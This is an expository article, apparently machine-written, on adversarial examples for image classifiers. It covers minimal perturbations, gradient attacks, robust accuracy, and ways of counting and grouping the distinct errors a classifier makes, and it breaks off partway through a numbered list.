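# Diverse adversarial examples: finding the different ways a classifier can be made to fail

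## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the smallest change that causes an error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, though a person would still judge the input the same way. The best-known cases involve photographs, where a change too faint to notice can switch a model's label from "whale" to "turtle". Adversarial examples matter because an attacker could exploit them and because they show how small a change can cause an error in a model that otherwise performs well.

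Most researchers who study adversarial examples look for the smallest change to an input that causes any error. Fewer look for several changes to the same input that each cause a different error, such as one that makes a classifier label a photograph of a whale as a turtle and another that makes it label the same photograph as a submarine. Both approaches depend on how the classifier assigns labels and how one measures the size of a change.

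### How a classifier picks a label

A classifier takes an input and assigns it one label from a fixed list of classes. For an image, the input is a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel if the image is in colour), usually scaled so that 0 means black and 1 means white. Research on adversarial examples often uses the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits from 0 to 9), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

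The classifier, now usually a neural network, uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. Many networks also apply a function called softmax to the logits, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 and that users read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the label.

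Suppose a classifier with the classes A, B and C receives an image of four grey pixels, each at 0.5, and outputs logits of 3.0 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.8 for C. It labels the image A, and softmax gives probabilities of about 60%, 22% and 18%. Darkening the pixels changes the logits, and the logit for B or C may eventually equal the logit for A. The inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score form the decision boundary between them.

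Geometrically, each four-pixel image is a point in four-dimensional space, and each CIFAR-10 image is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier's boundaries divide each space into regions with one label each. A change to an image causes an error when it moves the point across a boundary.

### What makes an example adversarial

The seed input x is the original input, which the classifier labels correctly, and y is its true label. An altered version x + δ is an adversarial example if its highest logit belongs to a class other than y, its pixel values still lie between 0 and 1, and y is still its correct label. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the first two conditions. The third depends on human judgement, which no formula captures, so researchers limit the size of δ instead. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020),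 a public ranking of defended models, uses limits small enough that the true label should stay the same.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). One of their figures shows unrelated photographs, each with a barely visible change, all of which the image classifier AlexNet labelled as an ostrich.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases of fooling a classifier to 1988 and to 2004, when researchers defeated the linear classifiers in spam filters. Later work was new in showing how small the change could be. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that spam researchers could alter every character of an e-mail, whereas researchers after 2013 looked for the smallest possible changes. They doubt that security concerns justify this preference, since a machine cannot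 tell a large change from a small one and often no person is watching. They argue that small changes matter for robustness, which is how well a model holds up under slight disturbances.

### The size of a change

The L∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose one person darkens all four pixels of the grey image by 0.25, and another darkens only the first pixel, by 0.4. L∞ measures the largest change to any single pixel, so the sizes are 0.25 and 0.4, and the four-pixel change is smaller. L2 combines the changes to all the pixels, which makes the four-pixel change larger, at √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5 against 0.4. L0 counts the altered pixels, giving 4 and 1.

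None of these norms matches human perception well. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built an attack for each of the three and declined to say which was best. In one case they made an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no viewer could detect.

### Two ways to pose the search

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, set the two standard problems side by side. The older one, which goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, is to find the smallest change that alters the label:

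minimise ||δ||, subject to: the label of x + δ is not y.

The solution is the minimal perturbation. The other problem fixes a perturbation budget, written ε, and looks for the worst that the model can do within it:

maximise the loss at x + δ, subject to: ||δ|| ≤ ε.

The loss is a number that grows as the model's scores move away from the right answer. The first problem yields a distance for each input. For most purposes, the second yields only whether the search found an error within ε. The second problem also underlies adversarial training, in which developers generate such inputs during training and teach the model their correct labels. Exact solutions exist only for small networks and special cases, so in practice both problems require approximate searches.

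As written, both are untargeted, which means that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong label, the target class t, so the condition "the label is not y" becomes "the label is t". Szegedy and colleagues used targets from the start. Carlini and Wagner also used them, attacking every wrong class in turn (on ImageNet, a random 100 of them) and reporting results for the easiest class, the hardest class and one picked at random. In a footnote, they describe an untargeted attack as a quicker, often less accurate way to run a targeted attack for each class and keep the closest result. Keeping only the closest result discards those for all the other classes. Even when a current evaluation uses targets, they may serve only to guide the search. In the scheme of Scionis and colleagues, a run aimed at one wrong class still succeeds if it ends in another.

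Attacks also differ in the access they need. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. NIST also recognises a range of gray-box cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Researchers favour white-box tests because these come closest to the worst case. Keeping a model secret offers limited protection because an attacker can construct adversarial examples on a substitute model and then try them on the hidden one, often with success.

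### Which pixels to change

White-box access speeds up the search because it gives the attacker the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. To increase the loss, the attacker brightens pixels with positive numbers and darkens those with negative ones. Backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks, computes the whole gradient with little computation.

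Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made a one-step attack out of this, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x).

The method moves every pixel by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%. A stronger neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

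Their explanation was that tiny changes add up. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker changes each of n values by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The L∞ norm of the change stays at ε however large the image is, but the effect grows with n. With ε = 0.01 and weights of average size 1, changing four values raises the sum by 0.04, and changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image raises it by more than 30. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions tend to cancel.

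It is less clear whether this argument explains adversarial examples in deep networks. It assumes that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found more non-linearity along the fast-gradient-sign direction than along random ones. The fast gradient sign method still produces adversarial examples, but its success is weak evidence for the linear explanation.

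Later attacks take many small steps instead of one. Projected gradient descent, the most common, recomputes the gradient after each step and moves the image back inside the budget if the step took it outside.

### The distance to each wrong class

For a linear classifier one can work out the minimal perturbation with pen and paper. The logit of class k is z_k = w_k · x + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights, one per pixel, b_k is a constant, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". The true class y leads class k by z_y − z_k. A change δ alters that lead by (w_y − w_k) · δ, so to bring it to zero the attacker needs

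(w_k − w_y) · δ = z_y − z_k.

Among all changes of a given L2 length, the one that makes the left side largest points in the same direction as w_k − w_y, and the left side then equals ||w_y − w_k|| × ||δ||. The shortest change that reaches the boundary with class k therefore has length

d_k = (z_y − z_k) / ||w_y − w_k||.

The numerator is the lead, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which the lead can shrink per unit of distance. For L∞, the denominator is instead the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_y − w_k, because the lead shrinks most when every pixel with a nonzero entry moves by the full amount allowed.

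In the four-pixel example, let w_A − w_B be (1, 1, 1, 1) and w_A − w_C be (3, 0, 0, 0). A's score is 1.0 higher than B's and 1.2 higher than C's. The L2 distances are 1.0 / 2 = 0.5 to B and 1.2 / 3 = 0.4 to C. The L∞ distances are 1.0 / 4 = 0.25 to B and 1.2 / 3 = 0.4 to C. The attacker reaches B by darkening all four pixels by 0.25, or C by darkening only the first pixel by 0.4 (slightly more in each case, to break the tie). The nearest error is therefore C under L2, even though B has the second-highest score, and B under L∞.

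In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) give this formula and take its minimum over k. The formula is exact at that minimum because no other class can overtake y with a smaller change. For the other classes it is only a lower bound, because a third class may have the highest score when the attacker reaches the boundary with k.

Because a neural network is not linear, DeepFool treats it as linear around the current image, estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class, steps to the nearest boundary and repeats until the label changes. The final change is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible, but it is much closer to the smallest than the change found by the fast gradient sign method. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the L2 norm of the DeepFool change averaged 0.19% of the image's own, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method.

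The paper defined the robustness of a classifier at x as the size of the minimal perturbation. This minimum over k is appealing because it gives one number per input, however many classes there are, and guarantees that no smaller change can produce a wrong label. It does not show which wrong label is nearest or how far away the others are.

### Robust accuracy

The minimum for each input also determines robust accuracy, the standard score for a whole model. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly under every allowed change of size up to ε. In practice, it is measured as the share for which attacks find no error within ε. If the minimal perturbations of four images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, robust accuracy is 50% at ε = 0.03 and 25% at ε = 0.06. The score at every budget therefore depends only on the minimum for each input, not on the distances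 to the remaining classes.

Exact robust accuracy is infeasible to compute for networks of useful size. An attack may find a larger change than the smallest one that causes an error, and its failure does not prove that no such change exists, so reported robust accuracies are upper bounds. These bounds can be very loose. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's softened outputs, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried.

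Croce and colleagues set the budgets that most papers now use. Under L∞, the budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet; under L2, it is 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A change within the L∞ budget can exceed the L2 budget. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in the ranking at 8/255. On average, they label 87.5% of unaltered images correctly and have a robust accuracy of 53.4%. The most robust model has a robust accuracy of 75.3% and labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly.

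These figures come from AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. It stops testing an input after the first error, whichever wrong label the classifier gives.

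## What the nearest error does not show

The case for looking beyond the nearest error has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A classifier can go wrong on the same input in several ways.
2. The minimal perturbation reveals only one of them.
3. The others can vary between classifiers in their number, their distance from the input and the harm they would do.
4. Therefore, two classifiers with the same minimal perturbation can have different weaknesses.

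An example with two small linear classifiers shows that the conclusion can be true. Whether it matters for real networks depends on how many wrong labels lie near a typical input, how far away they are, and how much harm each error would do.

### Two classifiers with the same minimum

Take an input made of two numbers, and let the seed input be x = (0, 0). The correct class always scores 0. Three wrong classes score w_k · x − b_k, with the weights

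w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 1), w_3 = (−1, 0).

At the seed input, wrong class k scores −b_k, so the correct class leads it by b_k. The difference between the correct class's weights and those of each of the three wrong classes has length 1, so the L2 distance to class k is b_k.

Classifier A has b = (1, 4, 5), and classifier B has b = (1, 1.1, 1.2). For both, the minimal perturbation is a move of 1 along the first coordinate, into wrong class 1, so a tester who records only that perturbation cannot tell A from B. Robust accuracy on this input is also the same for both at every budget, at 100% below 1 and 0% above it.

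Suppose the attacker can now move by up to 1.25. In A, classes 2 and 3 can score at most 1.25 − 4 = −2.75 and 1.25 − 5 = −3.75, so class 1 is the only wrong label the attacker can obtain. In B, class 1 scores 0.25 at (1.25, 0), class 2 scores 0.15 at (0, 1.25), and class 3 scores 0.05 at (−1.25, 0). The other wrong classes score below 0 at each of these points, so the attacker can obtain any of the three labels.

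Retraining can also affect the two classifiers differently. Suppose a developer retrains each one so that the boundary with class 1 moves from distance 1 to distance 2 and nothing else changes. A's minimal perturbation doubles to 2, but B's rises only to 1.1 because class 2 is now the nearest.

### How many wrong labels are within reach

In principle, a classifier with ten classes can give nine wrong labels for any input, and an ImageNet classifier can give 999. *Multi-attacks* (2023) gives evidence that a great many of these are reachable. It describes how a single change, added to more than 100 photographs at once, can make an ImageNet classifier give each photograph a wrong label chosen in advance. With C classes, there are C^n ways to choose target labels for n images, and each choice needs a different change. If a change exists for every choice, then n = 100 and C = 1,000 give 10^300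 separate regions around every image in which the classifier confidently assigns a label. The paper calls this a toy theory. It counts regions, which vastly outnumber labels, and does not show how close each label is to the image.

The minimal perturbation produces only one of these labels, and usually a predictable one. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, ran seven attacks against four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks had labelled correctly. They recorded how far each attack pushed the original label down the ranking of scores. DeepFool never pushed it below third place and almost always just swapped the top two labels. The original label was likely to stay near the top, since DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses a boundary. But a tester could usually have guessed the new label too, from the scores on the unaltered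 photograph, so the attack showed how far away the error was but little about what kind of error to expect.

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 19 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attack. The errors fell mainly into a few pairs of classes, which might suggest that there is little variety to find. Some pairs were similar in meaning, such as cat and dog or car and truck. Others tended to share a background, such as plane and ship or deer and frog.

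However, these were untargeted attacks, which yield one wrong label per image. A tally of those labels shows where the search tends to end up but omits other errors it could have found. Schwinn and colleagues suspected that the attacks were weaker because they explored too few classes, so they added random noise to the logits during the search to make it try others. In an extreme case, the noise cut one model's accuracy under attack from 18.1% to 7.5%, so the search without noise had missed many errors. On 15 of the 19 models, however, their complete method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with the best earlier method.

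A more direct test is to collect many errors for each image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026). For each image, they searched for the nearest error, then for the nearest error in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They recorded the wrong label each time and compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one.

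Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images, as intended. In most cases it also increased the number of different wrong labels among the 50 directions. For eight of the ten classes, the labels were also spread more evenly. Paiton and colleagues measured this spread by entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same label and grows as the labels become more mixed. Entropy rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer and from 1.56 to 1.97 for cats. Birds and ships were the exceptions, with entropy for ships falling from 1.74 to 1.39.

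So a network can have a larger minimal perturbation than another and still have more kinds of error around its inputs. Unlike the comparison between A and B, however, this one does not hold the budget fixed. The 50 directions reach farther out in the adversarially trained network, where the changes become visible from about the 20th direction, but only after the 50th in the ordinary network. Some of the extra labels may therefore lie beyond any budget a tester would use.

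In the same experiment, the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. Many other errors therefore lie only slightly farther away than the nearest one. In this respect real networks resemble B more than A, although several directions may lead to the same label.

*Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) represents such differences in distance with an "adversarial map", which links two classes if the distance between them is no greater than the largest change the attack can make. On this map, an attack can move an input only to a class linked to its own. If the largest change is 1.25, the correct class would have one link in A and three in B. Since the map uses a single distance for each pair of classes, it can be wrong about an individual image.

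### What each error would cost

Suppose the seed input is a photograph of a stop sign and a car acts on the classifier's label. The outcomes below are invented, but their order of severity is plausible. If the label is "no entry", the car halts for no reason. If it is "give way", the car slows down but may not stop. If it is "priority road", the car drives straight across the junction.

| Wrong label | Distance in A | Distance in B | Cost |
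|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give way | 4 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Priority road | 5 | 1.2 | 100 |

The nearest error is the least harmful one in both classifiers. At a budget of 1.25, the worst error an attacker can cause has a harm of 1 in A and 100 in B. A tester who stopped at the minimal perturbation would report a needless halt in both cases.

The number of reachable labels does not reliably indicate harm either. If "no entry" and "priority road" swapped places in A alone, A would still have only one wrong label within 1.25, but the harm from that label would be 100. At a budget of 1.05, A would then be far more dangerous than B, whose only reachable error would be the needless halt.

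Mopuri and colleagues make a similar point about real classifiers. Attacks are usually scored by their fooling rate, the share of images whose label they change, which counts all label changes equally. They note that confusing two breeds of dog is acceptable in some uses, but misreading a stop sign on a highway is not. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) builds this distinction into its measure of robustness, so a classifier that confuses an English foxhound with a fire truck should get a lower robust accuracy than one that confuses it with an Irish wolfhound.

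There is some evidence that the nearest errors on real photographs are also among the mildest. Mopuri and colleagues scored how close the old and new labels were in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and counted only errors below a similarity threshold. By this standard, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both look for small changes, generally did the least damage of the seven attacks. There were exceptions, such as when DeepFool made a network confuse brain coral with jackfruit, which look alike but have little else in common.

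Similarity in meaning is only a rough guide to how harmful an error is. Two speed-limit signs are close in meaning, but confusing them could kill someone. Mistaking a stop sign for a fire truck is a stranger error, but it might only make the car brake. A cost matrix avoids this problem by listing the harm for every pair of true and predicted labels, if someone can supply those values.

### Whether an attacker would bother

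Such costs depend on where the system runs and who wants it to fail. Serban and colleagues object that researchers who study minimal perturbations often claim consequences for security without describing the setting or the attacker. They too give the example of stop signs, which researchers had altered slightly to fool autonomous vehicles. An attacker could more easily cover or remove the sign, so the size of the smallest sufficient change would not matter to that attacker. Serban and colleagues argue that a claim about security needs a full account of the attacker's goals and means, including what the attack would cost compared with other ways to reach the same goal.

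*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued more broadly that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) contrasted such work with older research on spam and malware. A spam filter has attackers by definition, and every spam message it lets through is a security failure, whereas an image classifier may have no attacker who would gain from its mistakes.

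The harm an error causes also depends on the rest of the system. According to the later survey, a car that checks what its camera sees against a map can catch a misread sign before it causes harm. In the example above, a map that showed the stop sign might reduce the cost of "priority road" from 100 to almost nothing, even though the classifier and all its distances would stay the same.

Serban and colleagues accept that a subtle change can help an attacker, because an attack that nobody notices can keep working longer. They treat subtlety as an extra requirement that only some attackers have.

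Their objection is a good reason not to treat a minimal perturbation as a measure of security. It is not a reason to collect many different errors, because a list of every reachable label is as detached from real attackers as a single distance is. But it does favour deciding which labels would matter, and to whom, before starting the search. The cruder attack cannot produce some of those labels. Covering a stop sign, for example, removes the instruction to stop but does not make the car see a higher speed limit.

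Requiring small changes can also limit what a search finds. Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018), in *Structure-Preserving Transformation*, call this requirement unnecessarily restrictive for that reason. They altered the brightness of handwritten digits, giving all pixels of the same grey level the same new level, which preserved each digit's shape. The changes were obvious, but a person could still read the digits. The altered images reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained MNIST network from 88.79% to 9.79%.

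This result shows that a defence against small changes may offer no protection against large ones that preserve the true label. It is weaker evidence that the errors varied, because Peng and colleagues use "diversity" to mean that the altered images look different from one another. A network that gave every digit the same label would also score about 10%, so the errors behind the 9.79% score may not have varied.

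### Maximum confidence within a budget

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, accept that attackers have limits but deny that they would look for the smallest change. They call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Szegedy and colleagues used minimal perturbations to study how sensitive networks are, not to assess their security. An attacker who can change an input by up to ε has no reason to stop at the boundary, and would do better to use the whole budget to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer:

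maximise (highest logit of any wrong class − logit of the true class) at x + δ, subject to: ||δ|| ≤ ε.

Confident errors are useful to an attacker because they are more likely to transfer to another model. An input that barely crosses a substitute model's boundary may still fall on the correct side of the target model's boundary. Biggio and Roli also point out that confident adversarial examples broke several defences that had held up against minimal ones.

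Mopuri and colleagues scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how far it demoted the original label. Projected gradient descent, which can continue past the boundary, scored between 0.68 and 0.83 on the four networks, while DeepFool scored 0.02 on all of them.

Maximising confidence can also produce a different wrong label from the minimal perturbation. Suppose that class 2 in classifier B had the weights (0, 3) and b_2 = 3.3. Its distance would still be 3.3 / 3 = 1.1, but its score would rise three times as fast as before. With a budget of 1.25, the score for class 1 can exceed the correct class's score by at most 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and the score for class 2 can exceed it by at most 3 × 1.25 − 3.3 = 0.45. The most confident error within the budget is therefore in class 2, although the minimal perturbation leads to class 1.

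Biggio and Roli distinguish this attacker, who will take any error, from one who wants a specific wrong label. They tried the second kind of attack on the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot trained to recognise 28 objects, and made it mistake a laundry detergent for a cup. They plotted accuracy against the size of the allowed change, averaged over different target classes. This average includes labels other than the nearest, but it does not show which were easy to reach.

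Biggio and Roli go too far in one of their criticisms of minimal perturbations. They write that these can support guarantees only against an average level of change, not against the worst case. That is true of a tester who reports only the average distance. In the earlier example of robust accuracy, the four images had distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. Their average, 0.0425, doesn't show that two of them fail at a budget of 0.03. But a tester who keeps the separate distances can draw the whole curve that Biggio and Roli recommend.

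### What the minimum settles

The main argument in defence of the minimal perturbation is that it fully answers the question most tests are designed to answer, which is whether an input has an adversarial example within a given distance. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) defines this formally. An input x of class c has an ε-adversarial example if the classifier assigns some point within distance ε of x to a class other than c. The definition does not depend on which class that is or how many such points exist.

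Let d* be the size of the minimal perturbation. There is at least one error within the budget ε if ε is larger than d*, and none if it is smaller. Knowing d* is therefore enough to determine whether there is an error within any given budget, and the second-nearest error does not affect this.

A large enough minimum also protects against harm. If d* exceeds the attacker's budget, the attacker cannot reach any wrong label, including the most dangerous, so nobody needs to list the labels or estimate the harm each would cause. Below a budget of 1, classifiers A and B are equally safe from attack, however harmful the road sign errors in the table would be. A developer who could keep d* above the size of every change that might occur would need no other measure, and mistakes in estimating harm would not matter.

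Standard summaries over many inputs are complete in the same limited sense. Serban and colleagues describe two. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose minimal perturbation is at most ε, and adversarial severity is the average size of those minimal perturbations. For the four images above, at ε = 0.06, the frequency is 75% and the severity is about 0.027. Lower severity is worse because the errors are closer. Despite its name, severity does not measure how harmful the errors are.

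This defence is strongest when d* is known and larger than the budget. For large networks, testers rarely know d* exactly, and many images do have an error within the budget. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's review labels about 18% of the images correctly before an attack but incorrectly after an attack within the budget.

For those images, the minimum does not show which other labels an attacker could obtain, how much more change each would take, how harmful the worst of them would be, or how much a developer would gain by fixing the nearest error. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) finds the same gap in formal verification, which tries to prove that a network cannot produce an unwanted output, such as a steering action that would hit a nearby obstacle. The paper argues that a verdict of only "safe" or "unsafe"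 discards information, and proposes a hierarchy of unsafe outputs instead.

Some of these open questions are still about the smallest change, but to a label in a smaller set. For any set S of wrong labels, let d_S be the distance to the nearest input that receives a label in S. If S contains every wrong label, as it does in AutoAttack, d_S is the ordinary minimum, which is 1 for both classifiers. If S contains only "give way" and "priority road", d_S is 4 for A and 1.1 for B. If S contains only "priority road", d_S is 5 for A and 1.2 for B. The tester has to choose S before the search begins, which means deciding which wrong labels to treat as the same error.

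## When two errors count as different

A tester who wants to find several different errors needs a rule for deciding when two errors are the same. Suppose that an attack on a digit classifier produces four errors:

1. The classifier reads a 7 with a thickened stroke as a 1.
2. It reads a 7 covered in faint speckles as a 1.
3. It reads another altered 7 as a 9.
4. It reads an altered 4 as a 9.

These errors involve two wrong labels, 1 and 9, but three confused pairs: 7 with 1, 7 with 9 and 4 with 9. The thick stroke and the speckles may exploit the same weakness in the classifier or two unrelated ones. If the digits come from the amount on a cheque, a forger who wants a larger payment gains nothing from the first two errors and most from the last.

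Researchers have used at least five criteria, which need different kinds of information:

| Criterion | Two errors are the same if | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | the classifier gives the same wrong label | the classifier's outputs |
| Fault type | the true label and the wrong label both match | outputs and true labels |
| Fault cluster | an algorithm groups the two inputs together | a second network to describe the images |
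| Cause | they exploit the same weakness in the model | extra trained copies of the model |
| Cost | they do the same amount of harm | someone's estimate of the harm |

### Labels and pairs of labels

A failure category is the set of all adversarial examples that cause the same misbehaviour. For a classifier, the misbehaviour is usually a particular wrong label, so two 7s that it labels as 1 belong to the same category, however different they look.

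*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) introduces a testing tool called BayesWarp and turns this criterion into a measure called diversity of failures. The measure counts the distinct labels, other than the seed input's label, among the errors a search finds. The maximum score is low, only 9 per seed input with ten classes, and BayesWarp already scores 8 to 9 on two CIFAR-10 networks.

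BayesWarp records a failure whenever the classifier labels an altered image differently from the seed input. If the search turns a 3 into a 5 and the classifier correctly reads it as a 5, the tool still records a failure and may add a label to the count. The paper describes its failures as violations of stability, not correctness. It separately uses an image-comparison network to measure how similar the altered images are to the originals. But a high diversity of failures counts against a classifier only if the altered images still deserve their original labels.

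A fault type is a pair made up of the true label and the predicted label. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) takes this definition from *Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks* (Gao et al., 2022) and gives the example of a 7 read as a 1, written 7 → 1. Order matters, so 1 → 7 is a separate type. With ten classes, there are 10 × 9 = 90 fault types.

For a single seed input, the number of wrong labels equals the number of fault types, because the true label is fixed. The two counts can differ when a tester pools errors from several seed inputs. The digit errors above, for example, include two wrong labels but three fault types. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) uses fault types to judge how well a small set of test inputs represents a large one. If the large set reveals 60 fault types and the small set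 reveals 30 of them, the small set has a fault type coverage rate of 50%.

Fault types are less useful when there are many classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow 999,000 types, but its validation set has only 50,000 images. Even if every image produced a different type of error, a test on that set would find only about 5% of the types.

Finding more errors does not necessarily mean finding more fault types. Rahman and Eisty compared ways of choosing which adversarial examples to run first. In one test on MNIST, their own method scored 0.95 for the number of errors it found and 0.39 for how quickly it covered the fault types. A method that favours inputs unlike the training data scored 0.18 for errors and 0.95 for coverage. These figures may be unreliable, because a few of the paper's coverage scores exceed 1 when they should be fractions of a theoretical maximum.

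### How evenly the errors are spread

Counting labels or fault types does not show how common each one is. Suppose two sets each contain 100 errors from the same seed input. In set P, 97 errors share one wrong label, and three other labels appear once each. In set Q, four labels appear 25 times each. Diversity of failures is 4 for both sets, although nearly all the errors in P are the same.

Entropy, which Paiton and colleagues used to compare networks, captures the difference. If p_k is the share of errors with label k, then

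H = sum over k of p_k × log2(1 / p_k).

For P, this gives 0.97 × log2(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log2(100), or about 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits. For Q, it gives 4 × 0.25 × log2(4) = 2 bits. The effective number of labels is 2^H, the number of equally common labels that would have the same entropy. P has about 1.2 effective labels and Q has 4.

However, entropy depends on how the tester searched as well as on the classifier. On the same classifier, an untargeted attack might produce P, while 25 successful attacks targeting each of the same four labels would produce Q. Comparing the entropies of two classifiers is informative only if the tester attacked both the same way.

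Entropy also gives little weight to rare errors, which may be the most serious. If one of the three single errors in P made a car read a stop sign as "priority road", the car's developer would want to know about it even though it barely affects the entropy. A table of how often each label appeared would show it.

### Grouping errors that look alike

Two errors of the same fault type may need different repairs, and errors of different types may share one. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, wanted to count the underlying faults. In ordinary software, a fault is a faulty piece of code, and many inputs can fail because of it. A neural network has no such line of code to point to, so they grouped similar errors and treated each group as one fault. Their procedure has four steps:

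1. Collect every image that the classifier gets wrong, from both the training set and the test set.
2. Describe each image with 512 numbers from VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, and add the true label and the wrong label as two more numbers.
3. Compress these 514 numbers into fewer with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Find the clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and sets isolated points aside as noise.

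They tried several settings and chose those that gave compact, well-separated clusters. They also inspected heat maps of the image features to see whether the members of a cluster shared a pattern. Across six combinations of network and dataset, they found between 85 and 187 clusters.

The largest number of clusters, 187, came from a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10. Ten classes allow only 90 fault types, so the clusters must split at least one type into several groups. A cluster can also combine fault types, because the labels supply only two of the 514 numbers. Entering each label as a single number can make classes 3 and 4 seem more alike than classes 3 and 9, although the numbering is arbitrary.

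To validate the clusters, Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether retraining a network on part of a cluster would correct its errors on the rest. They took the ten largest clusters for each of two CIFAR-10 networks. For each cluster, they added a random 85% of its images to the original training set, retrained the network and tested it on the other 15%, repeating this five times. They also tested the retrained network on the other clusters. The original network had misclassified all of these images.

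After retraining, the network called ResNet20 correctly labelled 69% of the held-out images from the same cluster, compared with 29.8% of the images from other clusters. For the 12-layer network, the figures were about 65% and 27.7%. (The paper gives the first of these as 66.64%, but the ten results it lists average 64.64%.)

The gap suggests that the clusters are useful for planning repairs, but it is weaker evidence that each cluster has a single cause. Images in the same cluster look alike, so training on some of them should help with the others even if the network failed on them for several reasons. The gains on other clusters also show that the supposed faults are not fully separate, although some of these gains may come just from retraining the network. The smaller clusters remain untested.

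Applying the method to adversarial examples raises another difficulty. Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped errors on natural images, which they described using VGG-16, a different network from the one under test. An attacker tailors an adversarial change to the network under attack, so VGG-16 may respond to it only weakly. Two altered versions of one photograph could then end up in the same cluster even if they exploited different weaknesses.

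*DeepGD* (2023) uses the same clustering approach to score methods for selecting test inputs, on the grounds that the share of misclassified inputs is "highly misleading". The number of clusters is probably a better guide to the number of faults than that share, but it is still an estimate.

### Brittle features and blind spots

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, try to separate errors by their cause inside the model. They start from a theory, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, that a network learns patterns that help it predict the labels of its training images, including patterns that people do not see or use. Some of these patterns, called non-robust features, are predictive in ordinary images, but a small change can remove or reverse them. If an attacker adds a faint pattern typical of frogs to a photograph of a truck, the network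 labels it a frog because that pattern does predict frogs in ordinary images.

One experiment supports this theory particularly well. Crawford and colleagues repeated it by altering CIFAR-10 training images so that a classifier gave them randomly chosen wrong labels, then training a new network on the altered images with those labels. The training set would look mislabelled to a person, but the new network correctly labelled 62% of ordinary test images, far above the 10% expected from guessing. It must have learned from the faint patterns that the attack had added.

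Crawford and colleagues argue that other adversarial examples do not rely on such features. They call these adversarial bugs and describe them as blind spots of one particular trained network. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points tend to learn similar features, but should not have the same blind spots. This suggests a test:

1. Train four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random starting point.
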